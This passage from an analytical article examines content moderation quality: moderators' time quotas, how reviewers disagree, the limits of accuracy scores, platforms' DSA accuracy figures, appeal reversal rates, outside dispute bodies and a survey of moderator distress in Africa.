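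An hour for 55 posts allows up to 65 seconds each, more than three times as long as the Indian moderators had. Yet the participants initially disagreed on 71% of the posts. Their knowledge differed, with the journalists better at recognising misinformation and people who worked with the affected communities better at spotting slurs.

In Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, researcher Nuredin Ali gives the example of the Tigrinya word "Woyane", which means "revolutionary". Other groups may use it for a political party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front, or for Tigrayans as a whole. Platforms may protect an ethnic group from attacks that they would allow against a party, so the decision depends on who is speaking and whom they mean. A moderator who knows only the dictionary meaning won't discover the other uses by watching or reading for longer.

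But the participants also needed time to combine what they knew. After five rounds of discussion, disagreement fell to 40%. A majority vote could not replace discussion, since 51% of its labels differed from those the participants reached by talking. The researchers also interviewed 15 moderators, whose employer settled disagreements by majority vote. In an ethnic conflict, majority voting lets the larger group win even when it is wrong. The moderators complained that they had too little time to understand the policies and had to apply them under severe time pressure. The effects of knowledge and time are hard to separate, because a quota of 20 seconds per item can stop moderators from asking a colleague who knows the answer.

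The 71% is not an error rate, because two experts can disagree about a post without either being careless. Posts about a civil war are also harder to judge than most of what moderators see. Adult content, for example, can typically be identified without expertise in the local context, according to Ali. The researchers didn't vary the time allowed, so we can't tell how much the participants would have disagreed with 20 seconds per post or with five minutes.

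Volunteer moderators, who have no employer-set quotas, also disagree often. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines five years of their records from 24 communities on the discussion site Reddit. Across 4.3 million log entries, moderators disputed about one case in seven. The disputes often concerned trolling or coordinated raids on a community, where a user's intent is hard to judge. More viewing time would probably do little to resolve many of these cases, although checking the user's earlier posts might help.

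### Reviewers who know where to look

Reviewers can also miss a fault even when they have enough time and the right information. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI-generated video ads. Each ad lasted 15 seconds and had four or five scenes. Reviewers had to spot differences between the advertised product and its catalogue photos, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers or a suitcase wheel in the wrong place. The photos were on the same screen, so the task required little outside knowledge.

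Five reviewers checked 120 ads using software that flagged possible faults, and had to accept or reject each flag. Two reviewers, one of whom had taken part in the first round, then checked 60 of the same ads with the flags hidden. In the first round, a majority of the reviewers had marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes in these 60 ads. Without the flags, the two reviewers marked an average of 26%. The reviewer who took part in both rounds marked 57% with the flags and 19% without them two weeks later.

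Time alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. A typical review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without them, so Agarwaal and colleagues looked at unaided reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes. Reviewers in this group still marked only 35% of the scenes, compared with 65% for the aided majority on the same ads. These reviewers had spent about 12 times as long on a 15-second ad as London's TikTok moderators had for a video of any length. However, the researchers didn't assign the longer review times, and reviewers may have spent longer on ads they found confusing, so this comparison can't show what would happen if everyone had more time.

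It is also unclear how many of the extra marks were correct. Reviewers accepted 75% of the software's flags about products, but in a separate test, where people labelled scenes without seeing the software's output, only 46% of its flags were correct. Reviewers may have trusted the software too much, or the ads in the review round may have contained more faults, which would make a larger share of the flags correct.

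A rough calculation shows that the second explanation could account for the difference. In the separate test, the software flagged 47% of scenes and 46% of those flags were correct, so about 22% of all scenes were faulty and flagged, and 25% were harmless and flagged. Agarwaal and colleagues say that the software caught nearly all the faults, so it must have wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless scenes. In the review round it flagged 70% of scenes. If it performed equally well there, between 55% and 65% of the scenes were faulty and about 80% of its flags were correct. Accepting 75% of them would then be reasonable. But the two tests used different ads, and the software may have raised more false alarms in the review round. The researchers don't have independent labels for the ads in that round, which would settle the question.

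The reviewers rejected 153 of the software's 187 findings about pronunciation. For products, they accepted 90% of findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings. Rejecting a finding took a single click, so they had little to gain from agreeing with a bad one. The Indian moderator with the yellow words was in a different position, because her supervisor had told her to remove them all.

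The one reviewer who saw the ads both with and without the software's help sped up even though they had no quota. They spent a median of 4.4 minutes on each of the first 20 unaided ads, 1.9 minutes on the next 20 and 1.5 minutes on the last 20. The share of scenes they marked fell from 25% to 21% and then to 12%. With the software's help, they had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in the same three groups of ads, so the last group doesn't seem to have contained fewer faults. Boredom or fatigue may have shortened the reviews much as a quota would, and the reviewer found less as a result. But this is one person's session, and all four researchers work for Anoki, the company whose ads and software they were testing.

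## What a reviewer's accuracy score measures

An employer will notice that a hurried or tired reviewer is missing more violations only if someone checks the reviewer's decisions. On video platforms, quality analysts check moderators' decisions, and the results become an accuracy score. The score is meant to balance the quota by penalizing moderators who make mistakes when they rush. Whether rushing lowers the score depends on which decisions an analyst checks, how good the analyst is and how many violations the queue contains.

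### From a second decision to a score

TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes two main methods of checking reviewers' decisions. In quality sampling, a colleague or analyst rechecks a regular sample of past decisions. In reverse quality sampling, the platform puts items with known answers into the ordinary queue and checks how the reviewer handles them. These test items must look exactly like real ones, which is difficult if reviewers normally consult a user's history or if a case involved an urgent danger that has since passed.

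The moderators in the US lawsuit against TikTok described similar checks. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm complaint alleges that TikTok gave them weekly quizzes and had its own moderators recheck their work, and that their flags had to match exactly what TikTok's staff would have chosen. It also alleges that TikTok changed the tags nearly every day, sometimes through instructions in Chinese that moderators had to run through translation software. If so, a moderator could lose points for using the previous day's tag.

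In London, a quality analyst settles disagreements between reviewers about a post. Moderators whose low scores lead to a performance plan often dispute the analyst's decisions, according to one of them, who told Gebrekidan that he found the back-and-forth stressful and a waste of everyone's time.

A simple accuracy score counts all errors equally. Ten videos of beheadings left online lower a moderator's score as much as ten videos removed under the wrong rule. TSPA points out that the harm varies enormously, even between errors of the same type. Wrongly banning someone who hasn't used the platform for years does much less harm than wrongly banning a company that depends on it every day.

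Small samples also make scores unreliable. If an analyst checks 200 decisions, a single disagreement changes the score by 0.5 points, and chance alone would typically shift a score of 95% by about 1.5 points. An accuracy gap of 0.2% could reportedly decide a TikTok moderator's bonus in London, but TikTok would have to check many thousands of each moderator's decisions to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

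### Agreement and correctness

A moderator can match the analyst's decision and still be wrong, because they may share a misunderstanding. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, therefore measure agreement and correctness separately. They call agreement between reviewers "reliability" and calculate it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

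Here p_o is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means the reviewers always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

To measure correctness, Pinterest compares reviewers' decisions with a "golden set" of items labelled by highly trained specialists. If reviewers often disagree, the rule may be ambiguous or the training poor. If they agree with each other but not with the golden set, they are probably all making the same mistake and need retraining on that rule. An ordinary accuracy score can't reveal a shared mistake if the analyst checking the decisions makes it too.

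An analyst can also mark a correct decision as wrong. A moderator from Tigray may recognise "Woyane" as a slur in a post that an analyst without that knowledge would approve, and lose a point for it. Even the knowledgeable participants in the Tigray study often disagreed, so a moderator's score on such posts may depend heavily on who the analyst is.

At Pinterest, the majority decision of three non-specialists was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the decision of one. Using the majority decision can correct one reviewer's mistake, but not a mistake that most of the reviewers make.

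Even the golden set measures only how well people follow the written policy. TSPA warns that rigid or oversimplified rules can lead to decisions that look objectionable even when reviewers apply them faithfully. When the policy changes, Pinterest's specialists relabel the golden set. The company also ties every label to a version of the rules, so reviewers don't lose points for following a rule that was valid when they made the decision.

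### When approving everything earns a high score

Suppose a queue contains 1,000 videos, 30 of which break the rules, and an analyst checks every decision without error. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 without watching them is right about the 970 harmless videos and scores 97%, but has a recall of zero because they catch none of the 30 violations.

An active reviewer watches the videos, catches 24 of the 30 violations and wrongly removes 40 harmless videos. That makes 46 mistakes and a score of 95.4%, so the employer would rank this reviewer below the one who did nothing. The reviewer's recall is 80%, and the precision is 37.5%, because only 24 of the 64 removed videos were violations.

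Now suppose 400 of the 1,000 videos break the rules, and the active reviewer still catches 80% of violations and wrongly removes about 4% of harmless videos.

| | Idle reviewer, 30 violations | Active reviewer, 30 violations | Idle reviewer, 400 violations | Active reviewer, 400 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 0 | 24 | 0 | 320 |
| Harmless videos removed | 0 | 40 | 0 | 25 |
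| Accuracy score | 97% | 95.4% | 60% | 89.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | Nothing removed | 37.5% | Nothing removed | 92.8% |

The two reviewers' scores now differ by almost 30 points. But the active reviewer's score has dropped from 95.4% to 89.5%, which would miss a 90% target, even though the reviewer has not gotten worse at the job. Accuracy scores from different queues are therefore comparable only if the queues contain similar shares of violations.

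The general formula, with p for prevalence and f for the share of harmless videos that the reviewer wrongly removes, is:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

With these error rates, the active reviewer is more accurate than the idle one only when more than about 4.9% of the videos are violations. Cohen's kappa is a better measure for the first queue. The active reviewer gets 0.49 and the idle reviewer gets 0, because 97% agreement with the analyst is what we would expect by chance from someone who never flags anything.

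In many queues, an idle reviewer could meet the accuracy targets that moderators report. The original US complaint gave a target of more than 80%, according to WYSU (2022), but the amended version gives "up to 90%". Neither figure was tested in court, and the two could describe different teams or periods.

| Workplace | Target | Source | Prevalence up to which approving everything roughly meets the target |
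|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok contractors, US | More than 80% | WYSU: allegation in the original complaint | 20% |
| The same | Up to 90% | Joseph Saveri Law Firm: allegation in the amended complaint | 10% |
| TikTok, London | Above 90% | Gebrekidan: anonymous testimony | 10% |
| Commercial moderators, India | At least 95% | Chatterjee and colleagues: interviews | 5% |

The share of videos in these queues that break the rules is unknown. London moderators estimated that around 3% of the 1,000 videos they saw each day could be graphic, but this is weak evidence because graphic videos don't always break the rules and many violations aren't graphic. In the EU, there were roughly 13 removals per TikTok moderator per working day, which also suggests that violations can be rare, although a queue of user-reported videos may contain far more.

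A manager would soon notice a moderator who never removed anything, so the more realistic problem is that the score rewards a milder version of the same behaviour. If every error lowers the score by one point, a moderator gets the best expected score by removing a video only when it is more likely than not to be a violation. When there is a 30% chance that a threat is real, leaving the video up gives the better expected score, which is the opposite of what TSPA advises for cases of imminent physical harm.

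### What the platforms' figures count

TikTok reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 alongside 27.8 million removals in the EU. It attributed the figure to its "moderation systems", a term that could include people, and didn't explain how it was calculated. *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, a trade article from Mobile Marketing Reads, describes the previous figure of 99.1% as the accuracy of automated moderation, so the new figure probably measures the same thing.

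It is also unclear what the 99.2% is a share of. If it is a share of removals, about 222,000 removals were wrong, and the figure leaves out every violation that TikTok failed to remove. If it is a share of all uploads, software could score higher by removing nothing. TikTok removed about 0.5% of uploaded videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If roughly that share of videos broke the rules, leaving every video up would be the right decision for about 99.5% of them.

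The 97.6% figure for the second half of 2025 is clearer because it measures only the precision of automated decisions, which leaves out missed violations. But Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying the decisions were "confirmed as correct", without explaining who confirmed them.

The European Commission's standard template for DSA reports requires accuracy, precision and recall for automated systems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results, which cover the second half of 2025.

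| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

TikTok's recall of 93.8% may not measure the share of all violations left up, because TikTok must have left nearly all harmless uploads out of its count. At that recall, the software would catch 938 of 1,000 violations and miss 62. With a precision of 97.6%, it would also wrongly flag about 23 harmless items, for a total of 85 errors. If those 85 errors are 8.2% of everything TikTok counted, the set contains only about 1,037 items, and roughly 96% of them are violations.

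The recall figure also matches another number in TikTok's report. According to Social Media Today, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. The most likely explanation is that TikTok calculated recall only from violations that its software or its moderators eventually found, so a violation that both missed would not be counted. The fall in accuracy from 99.2% to 91.8% is also more likely to reflect a new definition than a sudden decline in the software.

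YouTube's figures resemble the idle reviewer's. They imply that, out of every 100,000 items, the software caught fewer than two of about 1,080 violations and was still 98.9% accurate. Software that approved everything would have the same accuracy to the nearest tenth of a point. It seems unlikely that YouTube's software is this ineffective, particularly as the company reports a recall of almost 100% for ads. The company may be counting cases that the software sends to human reviewers as misses. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its software misses almost half of the counted violations.

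The platforms therefore use the same term for very different calculations, so comparing the platforms by accuracy would be misleading. Trujillo and colleagues also found that TikTok's two official sources for the same six months disagree. Its transparency report lists 258.7 million actions it took on its own initiative under its terms, while the EU's public database of moderation decisions contains 169.2 million.

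### Errors by human moderators

The accuracy figures that Trujillo and colleagues tabulate for TikTok, Meta and YouTube all measure automated systems, not human moderators.

The closest figure is Meta's enforcement precision, the percentage of all removals that were correct, whether a person or software made them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reports these mistakes as less than 0.1% of all posts, which sounds much better because the vast majority of posts were never removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026.

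Human error may not explain why these figures are lower than the 96% and 97% precision that Meta reports for its automated systems in the EU. The lower figures are worldwide averages, and Meta may check the two sets of removals differently. Averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a brief period in late 2025.

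The best-known estimate of human errors comes from Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business, who calculated in 2020 that Facebook made 300,000 mistakes a day. He multiplied about three million reviewed posts a day by an error rate of one in ten. That rate came from Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that review teams were wrong in more than one case in ten for some types of content. Both figures are the company's own round numbers, and the estimate doesn't separate missed violations from wrongful removals. It is weak evidence about moderators in 2026, who work with different software and rules.

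Human judgement also affects estimates of how much harmful content stays online, because people label the random samples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the rise to better reviewer training and changed review workflows. The earlier reviewers may have missed about a third of this content, or the retrained ones may have been stricter. Only an independent standard, such as a golden set, could help distinguish these explanations.

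### Why platforms score reviewers anyway

Scores still have legitimate uses. Without rechecks, two people who post the same video could get different decisions depending on which moderator reviewed it, and nobody at the platform would know. TSPA recommends tracking how often reviewers reach different decisions on the same content, because frequent mismatches can indicate vague rules or differences in training between offices. Rechecks also help users directly, because an analyst who finds an error can reverse the decision.

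Patterns in the errors can be more useful than the score. If moderators in one office suddenly start making the same mistake, TSPA suggests that the office may have missed a training update. A manager who sees only individual scores might discipline 40 moderators for not following an update they never received. TSPA also stresses that inspections can only find quality problems, and that solving them takes better training, clearer processes or more resources.

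Accuracy scores do reveal some careless work. In the queue with 30 violations, a moderator who removed one video in ten at random would score about 88% and miss a 90% target. The scores are worse at revealing careless approvals, which are probably more common than careless removals under time pressure.

A larger random sample would help, but it requires much more checking. If an analyst checks 50 of the 1,000 decisions, the sample contains 1.5 violations on average, and about one such sample in five contains none. To estimate a recall of around 80% to within ten percentage points, the analyst would need about 60 violations, which means checking about 2,000 decisions.

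Test items take much less work. If a platform added 20 known violations to each shift of 1,000 videos, it would have 60 after three shifts, and reviewing them would take about 2% of the moderator's time. The idle reviewer would miss all 20 on the first day. Specialists would have to label the test items and keep replacing them, since TSPA warns that old examples may no longer resemble what reviewers see.

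Platforms would also have to report precision or the false positive rate alongside recall. Pinterest's golden set for adult content is well balanced between violations and harmless items, so approving everything gives a reviewer no advantage, but reviewers with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in recall and false positive rate. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, was only 0.9 points more accurate on this set than a single non-specialist when it used one of Pinterest's prompts. Its recall was 13.5 points higher, and its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher.

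## What appeal reversal rates show about errors

Users choose which moderation decisions to appeal, whereas the platform chooses which ones its quality analysts recheck. Each appeal produces a second decision to compare with the first, and the reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the original decision changes. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calls it the "closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". It can still differ greatly from the true error rate, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of the people whose posts a platform has moderated.

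### Complaints to the platform and to outside bodies

Article 20 of the DSA lets users complain to the platform, which then reviews its own decision. An uploader can contest a removal, an account suspension or a lesser restriction, and someone who reported a post can contest the platform's decision to leave it up. The platform can close a complaint without a ruling, for example if the user withdraws it or fixes the post. YouTube's median time to deal with a complaint was under a day, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

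Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body that an EU country has certified as independent. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) counts nine such bodies in eight countries. Users generally pay nothing, the platform covers the costs, and the body has up to 90 days to decide. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes taken to these bodies in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves.

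### Reversal rates at TikTok and YouTube

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's compilation covers only the second half of 2025, when very large platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decisions.

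Reversal rates vary widely between platforms. TikTok reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million appealed decisions, or about 7.1 million, while YouTube reversed 9.6% of 7 million, or about 670,000. The shopping platform SHEIN reversed 93.5%. These rates come only from Maynard's compilation, which uses numbers supplied by the platforms. A search found no rates for TikTok or YouTube for the first half of 2026. Social Media Today's summary of TikTok's report for that period covers users, removals and staff, but not appeals.

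According to Google's own report for the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions on appeal and upheld 193,764, a reversal rate of 56%. If the later figure of 9.6% measured the same thing, YouTube would have gone from reversing most appealed decisions to reversing fewer than one in ten within months.

A change in what YouTube counts is more likely. Complaints grew from about 490,000 to 7 million, and reversals more than doubled even as the reversal rate fell. The later total may include complaints about ads, which Google had listed separately, but adding those to the earlier figures only lowers the earlier rate to 40%, so they can't explain the whole drop. YouTube also seems to have changed how it treats repeat complainers. Google had reported that YouTube didn't restrict anyone's ability to complain, while Maynard's later figures include 1.5 million YouTube suspensions for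 clearly unfounded complaints.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that categories and labels also varied between services until the EU introduced a standard template for the second half of 2025. YouTube's two rates therefore can't show whether its moderation got better or worse.

Reversal rates also depend on what users are appealing. Most of YouTube's reversals in early 2025 concerned restrictions on earning money from a video. Google calls this an expected outcome and encourages creators to appeal if they think its systems made a mistake. Account decisions at Apple's App Store are much harder to overturn. *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple reversed only 8 of 370 such decisions, or about 2%.

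### How different error rates give the same reversal rate

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 videos and 5% of the removals are wrong. Uploaders appeal 8% of the wrong removals and 0.4% of the correct ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 400 of the 780 appealed removals, or 51%.

Now suppose 20% of the removals are wrong, and the platform makes its appeal form harder to find or gives vaguer reasons for removals. Only 2% of the uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed appeal, along with 0.475% of the others. The platform again receives 780 appeals and reverses 400 decisions.

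| | 5% of removals wrong | 20% of removals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 400 (8%) | 400 (2%) |
| Correct removals | 95,000 | 80,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 380 (0.4%) | 380 (0.475%) |
| Reversal rate | 51% | 51% |
| Wrong removals that nobody appeals | 4,600 | 19,600 |

The second platform makes four times as many mistakes, but its appeal figures are identical. The general relationship, with R for the reversal rate and e for the error rate, is:

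R / (1 − R) = k × e / (1 − e)

Here k is how many times more likely a wrongly treated user is to appeal than a correctly treated one. It is 20 for the first platform and about 4.2 for the second. A reversal rate equals the error rate only when k is 1, meaning users are equally likely to appeal whether or not the platform was right.

If k were 20 at TikTok, its reversal rate of 46.2% would correspond to an error rate of about 4%. If k were 4, the error rate would be about 18%. The ranking of the platforms by error rate is also uncertain. If k were 20 at TikTok and 2 at YouTube, YouTube would have the higher error rate, at about 5%, despite its far lower reversal rate. These values of k are invented, because we can't calculate the real ones without knowing which unappealed decisions were wrong.

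Platforms influence k through what they tell users. In a complaint about YouTube, the rights group GFF argues that users often can't tell why a post supposedly broke the rules, which leaves them little to argue against. Users who don't know the reason may also struggle to judge whether an appeal is worth making.

The formula also assumes that the second decision is always right. If reviewers recognised only half of the wrong removals in the first example, the reversal rate would drop to 26%, even though the platform had made just as many mistakes. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's concern that Meta's appeal process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to provide evidence. Meta denies breaching the law.

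A reversal can also result from information the first reviewer didn't have. Google says it may change a decision because the user has supplied new information. In such cases, the first reviewer may have decided reasonably on the evidence available, and more viewing time wouldn't have helped.

Google's report contains two examples of how much these measures can differ. On Google Maps, people rechecked a random sample of users' contributions, such as reviews and photos, and found that the automated moderation decisions were 88% accurate. That implies an error rate of about 12% (between 8% and 19%, allowing for the sample size). In the same six months, Google reversed 61% of the Maps decisions it ruled on after a complaint. Unlike the complaints, the sample includes harmless contributions that the software left alone, but this seems unlikely to account for a gap of almost 50 points.

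On Google Shopping, users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, and Google overturned 71% of the actions whose appeals it closed. It therefore overturned fewer than 0.05% of all automated actions. Neither the 71% nor the 0.05% measures how often the software is wrong, because a seller may fix a blocked listing or give up on it without appealing, whether or not the block was a mistake.

### What Appeals Centre Europe found

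An outside body has less reason than the platform to defend the original decision. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own policies. Its decisions take 65 days on average, so its reviewers work in very different conditions from a moderator who has 20 seconds per video.

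Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where the Centre reviewed the content, it overturned 1,714 decisions, or 59%.

| Platform's decision | Cases the Centre reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre decided another 7,378 cases, mostly account suspensions, without seeing the content. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default, though for content left up it may instead use the link the user provided. The Centre says that platforms sometimes claimed they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. A default decision shows that the platform failed to supply material, but not whether the suspension was right.

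Counting the default decisions as reversals would raise the Centre's overall reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Its first report combined the two, and TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* repeats the resulting claim that more than three-quarters of decisions went against the platforms. Maynard's figure of 85.5% for outside disputes in the second half of 2025 may also combine them.

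User Rights, a body in Berlin, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified overall, but 72.1% in cases where it carried out a substantive legal review. Eder and colleagues, who report both figures, work for either User Rights or Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is useful.

YouTube's results are particularly hard to interpret. Google reported that outside bodies reversed all 12 YouTube decisions they ruled on in the first half of 2025. But YouTube wasn't sending content to Appeals Centre Europe at the time, so some of these reversals may have been made by default. A YouTube spokesperson said this was because the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two sides later agreed on how to share data.

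Even the reviewed cases are heavily selected. About two-thirds of the disputes over content left up concerned hate speech, and the Centre overturned 70% of those decisions. For all other policies combined, it overturned just under half, slightly less than the 52% for removals. So the higher overall rate for content left up, 63%, doesn't show that platforms are generally worse at finding violations than at sparing harmless posts.

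Campaign groups also supplied many of the cases. Three organisations that monitor hate speech accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the Centre ruled against the platform in 68% of them. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes and overturned the platform's decision in every one. These groups know the rules and have good reason to pick clear cases, so we can't use their success rate to estimate how often moderators miss hate speech in an ordinary queue.

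The samples can also be small. The Centre reviewed only 83 of TikTok's removals and overturned 49% of them. Chance alone could move that figure by about 11 points in either direction, so its closeness to the 46.2% that TikTok reversed itself may be a coincidence.

Platforms often don't accept these verdicts. For the three monitoring organisations, the Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform followed the Centre's recommendation. Google reports carrying out none of the outside rulings against it in the first half of 2025. Nearly 90% of User Rights' TikTok cases ended in line with its recommendation, compared with around 13% of its Meta cases. An overturned decision therefore means that an independent reviewer disagreed with the platform, which may still believe it was right.

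### Hurried moderators and the mistakes nobody appeals

Software makes most removals, including 87% of TikTok's worldwide removals in the last quarter of 2025. In many successful appeals, a person is therefore probably correcting the software's mistake rather than one made by a moderator who had too little time.

The public totals don't show how many of the reversed decisions were made by people rather than software. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos that quarter and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe. Its software made 152.6 million of the removals, which leaves 22.7 million in which people may have been involved. Either group is large enough to contain all 8.4 million reinstated videos. To show the split, TikTok would have to report whether software or a person made each decision it later reversed.

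The person who decides an appeal may also be in a hurry, and a quick second look could easily repeat the original mistake. TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU in late 2025. If they had reviewed all 15.4 million complaints themselves, each would have handled more than 30 per working day in addition to the ordinary queue. However, TikTok may use software or other staff for some complaints, and the time they spend on each is unknown.

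Appeals are even less informative about violations that moderators leave up. The uploader of a threatening video has no reason to complain when it stays online. Someone else has to see it, report it, learn that the platform took no action and then contest that decision. At YouTube, only 5,782 of 489,532 complaints in the first half of 2025, or 1.2%, came from people whose requests to remove or block something had failed.

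The blogging site Tumblr received even fewer. *Appeals by Reporters*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 153 appeals of this kind, but 144 of them did not contest an earlier decision. Tumblr rejected eight of the remaining nine and approved one. We can learn almost nothing from these figures about how many violations Tumblr missed.

This matters for quotas because hurried moderators probably err mostly by approving. A moderator who approved everything would never face an appeal from an uploader. If a moderator removed only the most obvious violations and approved everything doubtful, uploaders would win few appeals, and the platform's reversal rate could fall while more violations stayed online.

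### What reversals do establish

When a platform reverses a decision, it concedes that the decision shouldn't stand, so the number of reversals is a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, as long as the second reviewers didn't wrongly reinstate many posts. TikTok's 8.4 million reinstated videos equal 4.8% of the videos it removed in the same quarter. This percentage is approximate because TikTok may have removed some of the reinstated videos in the previous quarter, but it suggests that at least one removal in about 20 was wrong. The true figure could be much higher because many uploaders never appeal.

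This minimum also helps check other company figures. If TikTok's 97.6% precision for automated decisions covers only removals, its software made about 2.5 million mistakes in the EU in the second half of 2025. But TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the same period. People must have made some of those decisions, and complaints can be about much more than removals, including account bans and reports that TikTok rejected.

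The figures fit better if the 97.6% covers all the enforcement actions that TikTok took on its own initiative. It reported 258.7 million of these, and the 7.1 million reversals are 2.8% of that total. That is close to the claimed error rate of 2.4%, so another possibility is that TikTok counts a decision as correct unless somebody successfully appeals it. The similarity could be a coincidence. But if TikTok does count this way, its precision figure misses wrong decisions that nobody contests, just as its appeal figures do.

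There are too few outside rulings to establish a minimum for a whole platform's errors, but they can reveal particular weaknesses. In disputes from digiQ, a Slovak digital safety group, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed. Most concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' software had missed or that had never been assessed. Understaffing may be one reason. According to Google's report, in mid-2025 YouTube had 6 moderators who had reviewed at least ten videos in Slovak that year, compared with 56 for Czech. The digiQ cases don't prove that understaffing was the cause, because they span several platforms and the group chose them itself, but they give platforms a good reason to check a random sample of Slovak posts.

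Appeal records could also help show whether quotas cause wrongful removals. A platform could randomly give moderators more or less time per video, then compare how many of each group's removals it later reversed on appeal. This would miss most violations that the moderators approved, so the platform would also have to recheck a random sample of approvals.

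## Strain from content, pace and monitoring

Extra time per video might prevent some mistakes and make moderation easier to bear, though how much easier depends on what causes the strain. Some of it comes from the content, such as footage of beheadings or child abuse. Some comes from the pace, because a moderator who has just watched a killing may have only seconds to classify it before the next video starts. Some comes from monitoring, since software and managers track moderators' decisions and time away from the screen.

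Disturbing content, a fast pace and close monitoring don't have to go together. A moderator who checks 172 harmless dance videos an hour is under time pressure but sees nothing disturbing, while a police investigator may study one abuse video all morning without a quota. Commercial platforms usually combine all three, which makes it hard to tell which one harms moderators. The answer matters for other kinds of review, because reviewers could face the same pace and monitoring in a job where the footage is harmless.

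### A survey of moderators in Africa

Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them for *Beyond Content Exposure*, presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. They recruited respondents by distributing flyers in online groups of African moderators, with help from members. Respondents had to speak English and received $15. The researchers excluded 14 people who finished the survey in under five minutes, because it normally took 12 to 15 minutes. They didn't recruit current Meta moderators, because a press investigation had just exposed Meta's secret new site and the company might have been watching its workers closely.

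Respondents filled in two standard questionnaires. CORE-10 measures psychological distress with ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more indicates severe distress. The Short Warwick-Edinburgh scale measures well-being from 7 to 35, with higher scores indicating better well-being.

| Group | People | Average distress | Moderate-to-severe or severe distress | Average well-being |
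|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 25.9 | 78% | 18.4 |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 21.1 | 47% | 19.9 |
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 17.2 | 32% | 21.9 |
| All African respondents, including seven others | 134 | 21.9 | 55% | 19.8 |
| Moderators in other regions | 160 | 10.7 | Not given | 22.7 |

The paper also gives 21.1 as the average and 47% as the share in the two worst categories for all TikTok moderators, but these figures can only describe former moderators. If 47% of all 78 TikTok respondents had been in those categories, that would be 37 people. Adding the 38 from Meta would make 75, but the researchers found only 74 in the whole sample. For all TikTok respondents, the average works out to about 18.9 and the share to 38%.

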